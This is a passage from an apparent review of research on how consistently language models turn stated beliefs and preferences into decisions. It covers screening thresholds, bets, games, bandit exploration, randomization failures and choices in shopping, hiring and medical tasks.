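Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 33.3%. The second offered a bet that would win two points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. The third told the model that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

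If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet is worth $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. In the third version, not screening has an expected loss of $2p$ and screening has an expected loss of $1-p$, so screening is better when $p$ is above one third. The best action is therefore the same in all three prompts.

| Chance of disease | Threshold of 33.3% | Value of the bet | Cost of not screening, and of screening |
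|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Don't screen | −0.25: decline | 0.50 and 0.75: don't screen |
| 40% | Screen | +0.20: accept | 0.80 and 0.60: screen |

The other sets used payoffs of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder compared the probability threshold in each prompt with the one implied by the model's decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructed thresholds most closely, and its implied thresholds were almost the same across the three descriptions of the decision. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B departed further from the instructed thresholds and used systematically different ones for equivalent prompts. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under another description. The paper notes that risk aversion could justify some of that reluctance, but these models would still not apply the 33.3%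 screening threshold that a user expects.

Concordance cannot detect this kind of error, because it depends only on the ranking of the cases. Suppose a model declines the two-to-one bet whenever it states a risk below 50% and accepts it otherwise. Its decisions are perfectly predictable from its beliefs, so it scores 1, but at a stated risk of 40% it gives up a bet worth 0.2 points on average. Strong models' decisions follow the order of their beliefs, and they also switch at nearly the right point, which is a separate result in their favor.

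Those beliefs can still differ between sessions. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for one case came from differences in the reasoning. Probabilities also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A model that states 40% in one session and acts on 30% in another may therefore have applied its belief correctly both times, because its reasoning led to a different belief in each session.

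### Confidence and bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models' confidence did not match their behavior. They argue that researchers usually measure confidence on fixed sets of questions, although people increasingly use models in long interactions where the model takes actions. One of their tests was whether models bet in the same direction as their stated beliefs.

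When a model's stated probability favors a bet, taking the opposite side is harder to justify than declining to bet. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, and a ticket that pays \$1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. Buying the ticket gains 10 cents on average. A cautious model might reasonably decline, but betting against the event at the same price loses 10 cents on average and adds risk, so neither expected value nor caution can explain it.

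Yamin and colleagues consider Pal and colleagues' study the closest to their own, but object that it has no formal account of when beliefs and actions should correspond. Their own study provides one, but it allows an agent to value anything, so it does not assume that a bettor wants to win. Bets that Pal and colleagues would count as contradictions can therefore be consistent under this account.

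### Beliefs and moves in games

A larger gap appears in games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two actions, A and B. The opponent chose at random with fixed odds, which the model had to infer from earlier rounds. The prompt gave all the payoffs, and the model had to answer with a single letter.

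Suppose A gives 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B always gives 5. A model that thinks there is a 70% chance the opponent will play A should choose A, because its expected score is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points. The researchers compared the models' actual choices with the best choice given their beliefs.

The researchers obtained the models' beliefs by asking for them and by training a probe, a simple formula that recovers the opponent's odds from the numbers inside the network just before the model chooses. In about 95% of games, the model's choice was worth less than the best choice given the probe's estimate. The same pattern appeared with the models' stated beliefs.

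The 95% figure overstates how badly the models did. Sobotka and colleagues compared the best choice with the model's full choice probabilities, so a model that picked the best action 99% of the time would still fall slightly short in every game. A better measure of the gap is that Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the distance between random play and the best possible play. A model that picked the better action about 67% of the time, regardless of the stakes, would do as well. Acting on the probe's estimate would have gained 96.2% of the points that Llama missed.

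Some of these mistakes have causes other than a failure to use beliefs. In the paper's sample prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If the researchers drew each payoff independently, about half of the games had such an action. A mistake in one of those games must come from how the model handled the payoffs or the answer format, because no belief about the opponent could justify it.

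The models' preference for the letter A explains some of their mistakes. When the best action was A, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was B, they gave it a lower probability that varied widely. After the researchers changed the labels, the models still favored the letter A rather than the first option. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise the payoffs.

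The researchers trained the probe on the true odds, so it shows that the network contains this information, but not that the network normally uses it. When they shifted the network's internal numbers towards a different belief about the opponent, its play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

### Preferences as incentives

A model's actions should depend on its preferences as well as its beliefs. Researchers have estimated these preferences by fitting rankings to thousands of paired choices, as described earlier. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly.

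They first fitted a ranking for each of seven models in each of four areas, which were countries, religions, animal species and government policies. In the first three areas, the options were about saving lives, such as those of people of a given nationality. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. They were told that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two texts in both orders without seeing the promise, and the majority decided. The rankings involved no probabilities, so the variation came mainly from the writing.

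Across 8,400 pairs, texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, excluding ties (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%), so any effect is small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

The same procedure did find differences when the prompt changed in other ways.

| Change to the prompt | Share won by the changed version | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 50% |
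| A direct appeal to do well | 76.8% | 50% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 50% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% | 50% |

The appeal to do well helped in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could tell.

A model could have real preferences and still write equally well for both outcomes. Choosing to save ten people of one nationality over ten of another doesn't imply indifference to the second group, and a model that cares about both has good reason to try hard for either. But this doesn't explain why the texts were no better when a preferred outcome was offered than when none was. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent ranking of outcomes is not evidence that those preferences motivate it in other settings.

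They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they advised and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore carry over to other choices between outcomes but not to effort. People's preferences affect their effort because effort is a burden to them. It is unclear whether writing a better essay is any burden to a language model, or whether a model normally adjusts its effort to what it stands to gain.

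### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the measures. The table compares how three hypothetical choosers would do on the tests of belief and action, given enough data. The last column is for a decision in which the chooser is told to use a threshold of 33.3%.

| Chooser | Independence test | Concordance | Follows the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts at 50% and states its belief exactly | Passes | 1 | No |
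| Acts at 33.3% but misstates its belief at random by up to ten points | Fails | High | Yes |
| States random numbers and acts at random | Passes | 0.5 | No |

Of the three choosers, the second is the most useful adviser, but it is the only one that fails the independence test. A model can therefore "fail" such a test even when its beliefs predict its actions.

Model strength also explains part of the conflict. In Smolin and Wilder's study, weaker models were less predictable and more affected by the description. In the medical study, Llama 4 Scout's stated risks were on average the poorest summary of its diagnoses. In the games, the gap mostly disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini with two actions but returned with three.

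The effect of a model's strength is harder to separate from the effect of being able to reason. The models in the main game experiments had to reply with one letter, while those that answered 16 prompts per case could reason each time, perhaps by working out a probability and comparing it with the threshold. The medical study gives the cleanest comparison because it ran GPT-5 at two reasoning settings. The average gain from knowing the action was 4.9% with high reasoning and 6.2% at the other setting, a difference well within the margin of error.

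Neither strength nor reasoning explains the results on abstention, where fairly recent models hardly changed their behavior as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues checked whether high penalties had changed the models' confidence. Average confidence stayed almost constant and separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so the models had a usable signal but did not act on it.

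The difference may depend on what the model is uncertain about. In the screening prompts, the uncertain event is a fact about a patient, and the prompt asks only for a decision. On an exam question, the uncertain event is whether the model's own answer is right, and the model must both work out an answer and decide whether to give it. Similarly, models from 2024 calculated expected value for a prize hidden in a box but seldom for a science question with identical scoring. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by giving the same current models matched payoffs for both kinds of event.

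## Tasks in which a good chooser varies its choices

Giving the same answer every time is a mistake in some tasks. A chooser that has to learn which option is best must try several of them and should change its choices in response to evidence. A player whose opponent can exploit a pattern must be hard to predict, which requires real randomness.

### The bandit task

Researchers use the bandit task, named after slot machines, to study learning by trial and error. Each option pays out at random, at a rate the chooser doesn't know. A language model's answers can also vary. In each round the chooser picks one option and sees its payoff, with the goal of earning as much as possible over all the rounds. The chooser's own choices determine which payoffs it sees, whereas Ge and colleagues' questions provide lists of past payoffs.

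A chooser that always takes the option that looks best can get stuck with a worse one. Suppose one option pays \$1 in 75% of rounds and another in 50%, and a chooser tries each once. There is a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.25) that the worse option pays and the better one doesn't. The better option's average is then zero, while the other's will always stay above zero. A chooser that always takes the higher average will therefore never return to the better option. It will lose an average of 25 cents a round compared with someone who knows the odds, a shortfall called regret.

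The upper-confidence-bound rule avoids the trap by adding a bonus for options with few tries. If option $i$ has an average payoff of $\bar x_i$ after $n_i$ of the $t$ rounds so far, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here is a worked round after 12 tries.

| Option | Tries | Wins | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.41 |
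| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 1.62 |

The rule picks B, although A has won twice as often per try. If B loses this time, its total falls to 1.38 and A's rises slightly to 1.42, so the rule goes back to A. The rule doesn't use chance because, as *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) points out, the data fully determine the bonus. Other rules do use chance. The epsilon-greedy rule usually takes the best-looking option but occasionally picks one at random. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible win rate for each option, based on the evidence so far, and picks the option with the highest draw.

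### Models that learned faster than people

The Iowa Gambling Task is a bandit task with four decks of cards. Two decks give more points per card but carry larger penalties that make them worse in the long run. For example, a bad deck might give 100 points per card and deduct 1,250 once every ten cards, an average loss of 25 per card. A good deck might give 50 and deduct 250 equally often, an average gain of 25.

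*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compared five models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) with 120 people over 80 rounds. All five models chose the good decks significantly more often than people did. All except GPT-4o also learned faster than people and scored close to the upper-confidence-bound and epsilon-greedy rules.

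The researchers also fitted a learning formula to the choices. By this measure, the models were more consistent than people, meaning they more reliably chose the deck with the highest estimated value. They also gave old payoffs more weight than people did. The models' prompts listed every earlier choice and payoff, while people apparently had to remember them, so the written record may explain part of the models' advantage. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks, while each model chose one of them more often. The two decks were equally valuable, so this did not put the models at a disadvantage.

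In a third task from the same study, players had to match cards by a hidden rule that changed without notice. Four of the models outscored people, and DeepSeek-R1 equaled them. But every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more errors by sticking with an old rule than by choosing at random, while people made more errors by choosing at random.

### Models that explored poorly

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) found in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* that most models explored less well than people in the video game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs work, about 1.3%. A pair always gives the same result, so players are uncertain only because they don't know the recipes.

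| Player | Elements found in 500 tries |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

Good players favor elements that lead to many new ones. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. The three weaker models mostly favored elements they had seldom used and gave almost no weight to what an element might lead to. Raising the temperature made them try more new pairs, but most of those pairs produced nothing. The reasoning model o1 took into account both how seldom it had used an element and what the element might lead to. It may also have remembered recipes from lists that players have published online, though the other models could have seen those lists too.

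Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4o. It did better than people when choosing among four decks but worse when combining hundreds of elements, so the task must explain part of the difference. A few tries of each deck reveal a lot, whereas a player who tries alchemy pairs without a plan will nearly always fail. The format may also have mattered, because GPT-4o gave reasons before each choice of deck but could reply only with a pair of elements in the alchemy game.

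*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two influences better by comparing models with and without reasoning on two bandit tasks. One had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. The other had four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. Reasoning increased the models' tendency to seek out uncertain options, raising it to human levels in the two-option task. In the four-option task, the models still explored less effectively than people.

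### Exploration results from 2026

When models must answer with one token, they explore very little. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, option X gave a reward in 75% of rounds and option Y in 25%. At temperature 0, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose X at least 95% of the time. This may not reflect fast learning, because X was always the better option and the models tended to pick it first anyway. The experiment can't show whether they would have found a better Y. At temperature 2, Gemini chose the better option only 65% of the time, so the added noise was not useful exploration.

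An option's name can also stop a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for always taking the best option, to 1, for always taking the worst. Random choice scores 0.5. With meaningless labels, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored about 0.15, the same as the upper-confidence-bound rule. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen scored between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the story, and OLMo 3.1 32B between 0.79 and 1.00. Gemini stayed between 0.17 and 0.27. The payoffs had no noise, so a model that reasonably tried "Highest" first could still have found the best option by trying each one once.

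In some tasks, too much exploration hurts performance. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players looked for the one button in four that lit up red 90% of the time instead of 50%. They pressed buttons for two to 15 rounds and then guessed which button it was, and only that final answer counted. The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever button currently seems most likely to be the biased one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Extended reasoning cut the models' losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but cut their losses from collecting poor evidence by only 3.0. Every model collected worse evidence than people did, though for one model the difference was not significant.

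Current models can vary their choices too much or too little. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search for the best of 160,000 candidates, limited to 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could test a new candidate or retest an earlier one. The search started from a candidate worth 6.87, and the best was worth 8.76.

| Chooser | Share of measurements spent on repeats | True value of final pick |
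|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The scripted rule repeated its current best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tried that candidate's neighbors. It beat every model here, although Karim and Keon chose the number of repeats afterwards to suit the rule. The models' results were close to each other even though they spent their measurements very differently. The gaps were much larger on real protein data, where DeepSeek's pick was worth 0.84, GPT-6.1 Sol's 6.36 and the rule's 6.09.

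Some models repeated candidates too often, partly because most of the new ones they named were unworkable and the simulation rejected them. All three heavy repeaters repeated less when given a list of untried candidates, but a summary of their own measurements made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too little, often picking its winner based on a single lucky reading.

### What predictability costs

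Rock-paper-scissors shows why some games require randomness. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Suppose the loser pays the winner \$1, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows what each reply earns on average against this player.

| Reply | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average per game |
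|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | \$0 | −\$0.25 | +\$0.25 | \$0 |
| Paper | +\$0.50 | \$0 | −\$0.25 | +\$0.25 |
| Scissors | −\$0.50 | +\$0.25 | \$0 | −\$0.25 |

An opponent who notices the habit can play paper every time and expect to win \$25 over 100 games. If the player chose each move a third of the time, the opponent would break even on average with any move. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

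### Tests for randomness

The simplest test compares how often each move occurred with how often it should have. The chi-square statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

where $O_i$ is the observed count and $E_i$ the expected one. If the rock-lover plays 50, 25 and 25 times in 100 games, the statistic is 12.5. Truly random play would reach that about 0.2% of the time.

The statistic grows with the number of games, so even a tiny bias becomes significant eventually. Total variation distance measures how large the bias is:

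$$\delta=\frac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|$$

Here $P_i$ is the target probability of move $i$ and $Q_i$ is its observed share. The distance for the player who favors rock is ½ × (1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.17. For someone who always plays the same move, it is 0.67. Over 100 games, a perfect randomizer would have an average distance of about 0.06 due to chance.

Both tests ignore the order of the moves. A player who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each move equally often but loses every game to anyone who spots the cycle. Researchers therefore also check whether one move predicts the next. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) sorts each move by whether it repeats the last one, would beat it or would lose to it. In random play, each of these happens a third of the time. To find longer patterns, researchers calculate the correlation between moves two, three or more rounds apart.

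### Models that state the rule and break it

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, asked 20 models to work out the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. Every model correctly answered that each move should have a one-third chance, but over 100 separate games at temperature 1, their choices were far from an even split. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, at a distance of 0.11 from it. The distance was 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.64 for Claude 3.7. Qwen 2.5 Max chose the same move every time.

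Eleven of the models favored rock whatever order the prompt listed the moves in. Replacing the names of the moves with meaningless strings of letters still left the choices uneven, and they then depended heavily on the order of the options. Neither using larger models nor changing the temperature made the choices even.

These models faced no opponent, and always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against someone who picks at random. The skew becomes harmful when an opponent can learn it, which is easy if anyone can query the same model. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) calculated the harm in a game where a guard inspects one of four servers and an attacker picks one to attack. A guard who inspects each server with equal probability lets 75% of attacks through. The researchers told three Gemini models to do this so that an attacker could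 not exploit them. An attacker who knew the models' actual tendencies would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against the other two.

### "Failure to Mix"

To test unequal probabilities, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. They repeated each request 100 times in separate conversations. The task had no uncertain outcome, so only the answer should have varied. All eight models nearly always answered "0" when the stated probability was below 50% and "1" when it was above. For example, when asked for 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of runs. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum barely changed this pattern.

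When the researchers asked for two answers in one reply, the second compensated for the first. With a 49% target for "1", the models tended to write "0" and then "1", although two independent answers would both be "0" about 26% of the time. Longer series were closer to the target on average but too regular. With a 15% target, ten independent answers would include no "1" in 20% of series, exactly one in 35% and exactly two in 28%. Most of the models wrote exactly one "1" in the great majority of series, while Qwen 3 wrote none in 98.8% of them.

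Gu and colleagues found the same trade-off between even frequencies and unpredictability. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose digits much more evenly when it could see its earlier choices, but it avoided repeating recent ones. When they requested a long list at once, the digits sometimes repeated every ten places. A model can't see its choices from separate conversations and balance them, so its bias shows up in the frequencies. Within one conversation it can correct the frequencies, but an opponent can then use its past choices to predict the next.

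### What a random number generator changes

A model that can run code can use a program to choose at random. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right proportions when told to use code. But the program needs a different seed, or starting number, each time. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the models' code usually set no seed, and the system that ran it seems to have used the same seed in every session, so the results repeated. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction.

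A model can also choose randomly without code if the prompt contains a random number. Given 0.639 and seven colors, a model can multiply to get 4.47, drop the decimals and take the color numbered 4, counting from 0. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more did this well enough to pass the chi-square test. When the models invented their own seeds, the method did not help, because they favored certain seeds. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) had more success by asking a model to write a random string and derive its move from that, which let it play about evenly against a strong rock-paper-scissors opponent. This may have worked better because a long string can contain more randomness than a single number.

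None of these methods helps if the model fails to identify that a task calls for randomizing. In one of Yang and Zhang's games, a start-up sells either a luxury or an affordable product, and a larger rival wants to match its choice. The start-up earns \$10 million if it alone sells luxury, \$15 million if it alone sells affordable, and nothing if the two match. Choosing luxury 60% of the time guarantees it an average of \$6 million whatever the rival does. In an example printed in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead chose luxury based on a guess about what the rival would expect, so a rival able to follow the same reasoning would match it and leave it with nothing.

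### How one model can be both erratic and predictable

Models fail to vary their answers on request, even though earlier sections described models that changed their answers when they should not have. The software draws each token at random using the probabilities the network computes. To answer "1" 49% of the time, a model has to give "1" a 49% chance across all the texts it might write, and stating that target in the prompt does not directly set the chance. If the model reasons first, the reasoning usually determines the answer, and nothing ensures that it will lead to "1" 49% of the time.

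Training may make models worse at varying their answers. If a model is rewarded for matching a single correct answer, and "0" is correct 60% of the time, always answering "0" earns the reward in 60% of cases. Answering "0" 60% of the time and "1" otherwise earns it in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one right answer causes the step function. Gu and colleagues found some support for this when they asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the version with further training gave a single digit 66%.

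Gemini 2.5 Pro showed two faults when Yang and Zhang asked it to choose between pairs of words, such as "cat" and "dog", with set probabilities. When they requested each word 50% of the time, its answers varied, but the proportions depended on the words and their order. When they requested the first word 49% of the time, it always chose the second. Lowering the temperature would make the answers at 50% vary less but would not change those at 49%, which were already all the same.

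## Tests on tasks that resemble real use

Most of the choices people give to models are part of practical tasks, such as picking a product, routing a complaint or recommending a treatment. The options come as descriptions rather than odds, and there is often no agreed right answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models' consistency on such tasks and found many of the faults seen with gambles and portfolios. In several studies, the set of options or the situation affected choices more than random variation between runs did.

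### Eighteen watches and 8,807 menus

In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each choose an Apple Watch to buy. The menus came from a set of 18 watches and included every pair, every group of three and 3% of the groups of each larger size, 8,807 menus in all. They gave each model every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order, and required it to reply with only a number. The prompt described each watch and its price, so the choice involved no uncertain outcomes. The answers could vary between runs, partly because the order of the watches changed.

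The test was whether the choices fit some mixture of fixed rankings, the condition that Song and colleagues tested on pairs of gambles. Here the model would draw a ranking of all 18 watches for each choice and take the highest-ranked watch on the menu. If ranking $\pi$ has probability $v(\pi)$, the chance of choosing watch $x$ from menu $D$ is

$$q(x,D)=\sum_{\pi:\;x\text{ is top of }D}v(\pi)$$

Any ranking that puts A first among A, B and C also puts A above B, so a mixture of rankings can't choose A more often when C is added. If a model picks A in 50% of runs when offered A and B, but in 60% when C is also offered, no mixture of rankings fits its choices.

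The distance from the ideal is the gap between the observed choice rates $\hat p$ and the closest mixture:

$$d=\min_q\sqrt{\sum_D\sum_{x\in D}\big(\hat p(x,D)-q(x,D)\big)^2}$$

In the example with two menus, the closest mixture chooses A about 54% of the time from both, and the distance is 0.09.

Both models clearly failed. The distance was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek. Over the 8,807 menus, Luna's distance is about what would result from moving 10 percentage points from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek's is about what would result from moving 5.

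Chang and colleagues treat DeepSeek's shorter distance as a smaller departure from rationality, but DeepSeek may only have chosen more randomly. A model that picked every watch equally often would have a distance of zero, just as one that flipped a coin would pass the mixture test on pairs. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that, when given the same menu twice, Luna chose different watches roughly half the time and DeepSeek about 70% of the time.

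Shuffling the watches does not rule out position as the cause either. Suppose a model assigns A a value of 1, B 0.5 and C far less, then adds 0.7 to whichever watch is listed first. Between A and B, it picks whichever comes first, so A wins half the time. When C is added, A wins if either A or C comes first, which is two thirds of the time. The model fails the test even though its underlying values never change. The result shows that the other items listed affect what a shopping agent buys, but it can't show whether the cause is changing values or a preference for the first item.

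### Prices that a model attributes to a person

Some agents ask a model to estimate the dollar value a user would place on different options, then act on those estimates. If the user would pay at most \$50 for A and \$30 for B, then \$20 is fair compensation for swapping A for B. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models' answers are consistent in this way in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

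Each model received a short statement of a traveler's or tenant's priorities, for example that a low fare matters most. Some questions asked for the most that the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Others gave two offers with prices and asked how much to add to the second price to make the person indifferent between them. For example, if buying A at \$45 would leave the person \$5 better off and buying B at \$20 would leave them \$10 better off, the answer should be \$5. Each model answered each of the 300 questions 15 times, in separate sessions. None of the questions involved uncertain outcomes, so the only variation was in the models' answers.

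For each statement of priorities, the researchers fitted one value per item to a model's average answers. The table gives the typical error of this fit.

| Items | Error as a share of price, across models | Questions per fit | Values the fit could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2.1–5.0% | 38 | 19 |
| Apartments | 1.6–6.1% | 39 | 21 |
| Hotels | 18.9–44.9% | 23 | 3 |

The hotel figures look worse partly because of how the tests were designed. The hotel fits used three values for 23 answers, while the flight fits used one value for every two answers and so could match conflicting answers more closely. The hotel questions also included odd offers, such as a half-star room for \$1,000.

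The errors sometimes changed the decision. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the separate valuations clearly favored one offer and the direct question clearly favored the other. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals. In those cases, an agent that relied on separate valuations would book a different flight from one that asked the direct question, even with the same model and customer. Adding up many small trade-offs could also increase the error. When the researchers split one change into 16 steps instead of two, GPT-OSS 120B's average error rose from 8% of the price to 36%. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which answer a real customer would endorse, and people's stated prices also shift with the question.

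*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found a similar conflict in mental health advice. It had 29 models recommend treatments and, separately, rate them. Depending on the model, 3% to 14% of recommendations were treatments that the same model had rated as poor for that case. This often happened when the question asked for a particular type of treatment, which left fewer good options.

### The same choice inside different tasks

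Mazeika and colleagues treated a model's fitted values as a property of the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those values stay the same when the task changes. Five models made the same paired choices both with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having cooler people or being more democratic. In another, they compared 50 outcomes, such as averting a death or receiving \$1 million.

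The task changed the pattern of choices between countries in 37% of the statistical tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the question changed the pattern in three of 30 tests, and changing the temperature did in eight of 150. Chance alone would produce about that many at the usual 5% threshold, so this experiment gives no real evidence that rewording or temperature mattered.

The 50 outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the trade-offs between outcomes were less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their values was 2.47 times as large in the task where it was highest as in the task where it was lowest. Noise must account for some of that gap, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true ratio were the same in every task. But some of the shifts in ranking would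 matter to anyone auditing a model's values. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when it had no stated task.

When a model writes a Reddit post, it may choose what would fit such a post rather than what it prefers. Trhlik and colleagues leave that question open. The distinction matters less to a company deploying the model, because the choice ends up in the text either way. A test that doesn't give the model a task is a poor guide to that choice.

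### Tickets, alerts and job applicants

Adding a third option can reverse a model's choice between two workplace actions. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, reports tests of GPT-4o-mini on five office tasks. Each task had ten cases, five possible actions and five styles of instruction. For each case, the model chose one action from each of the ten possible pairs and from each of five groups of three.

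In one hiring case, the applicant had five years of Python experience but no computer science degree. The model chose "phone screen" over "hold" when those were the only options, but chose "hold" when "reject" was also available. Marketing researchers call this the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes the middle one more attractive.

| Task | Cases with one consistent ranking | Reversals after adding an option |
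|---|---|---|
| Triage of technical alerts | 92% | 2 |
| Routing of support tickets | 88% | 3 |
| Purchase approval | 84% | 8 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 9 |
| Job screening | 74% | 15 |

These figures come from temperature 0. Each task had 250 three-option menus, so even in job screening the reversals affected at most 6% of them. Random choices would produce a consistent ranking in about one case in 2,000, so the model's choices were far from random. At temperature 0.7, with 20 runs per menu, the model gave mixed answers on only 8% to 12% of menus, so its contradictions mostly came from choices it repeated on every run.

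The pass rate for fitting a mixture of rankings was 20 to 30 percentage points lower than the rates in the table. This gap may overstate how inconsistent the models are, because the test makes no allowance for sampling error, and one stray answer in 20 can make a consistent model fail.

The evidence has other weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and wrote the cases itself. According to the documentation, only 150 of the 250 combinations of case and instruction had enough data, which is hard to reconcile with a table that covers all five tasks. The project distributes the raw responses with its software, so anyone can recount the reversals. A clearly worse third option also changed the odds between the other two in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio menus.

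### Repeated recommendations in medicine, hiring and finance

Language models can change their recommendations when asked about the same uncertain medical decision more than once. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six models about four hospital decisions, five times each. One was whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. The recommendation was the same all five times in 12 of the 24 model-case pairings and split three to two in six. The models also disagreed with each other on every case, which is less surprising because the researchers chose decisions on which doctors differ.

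Newer models still sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* asked four models about each of 107 patients with liver, bile duct or pancreatic disease four times. Later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Gemini was the most consistent, but it agreed with the hospital's specialists no more often than GPT-4o, the least consistent (67% against 73%).

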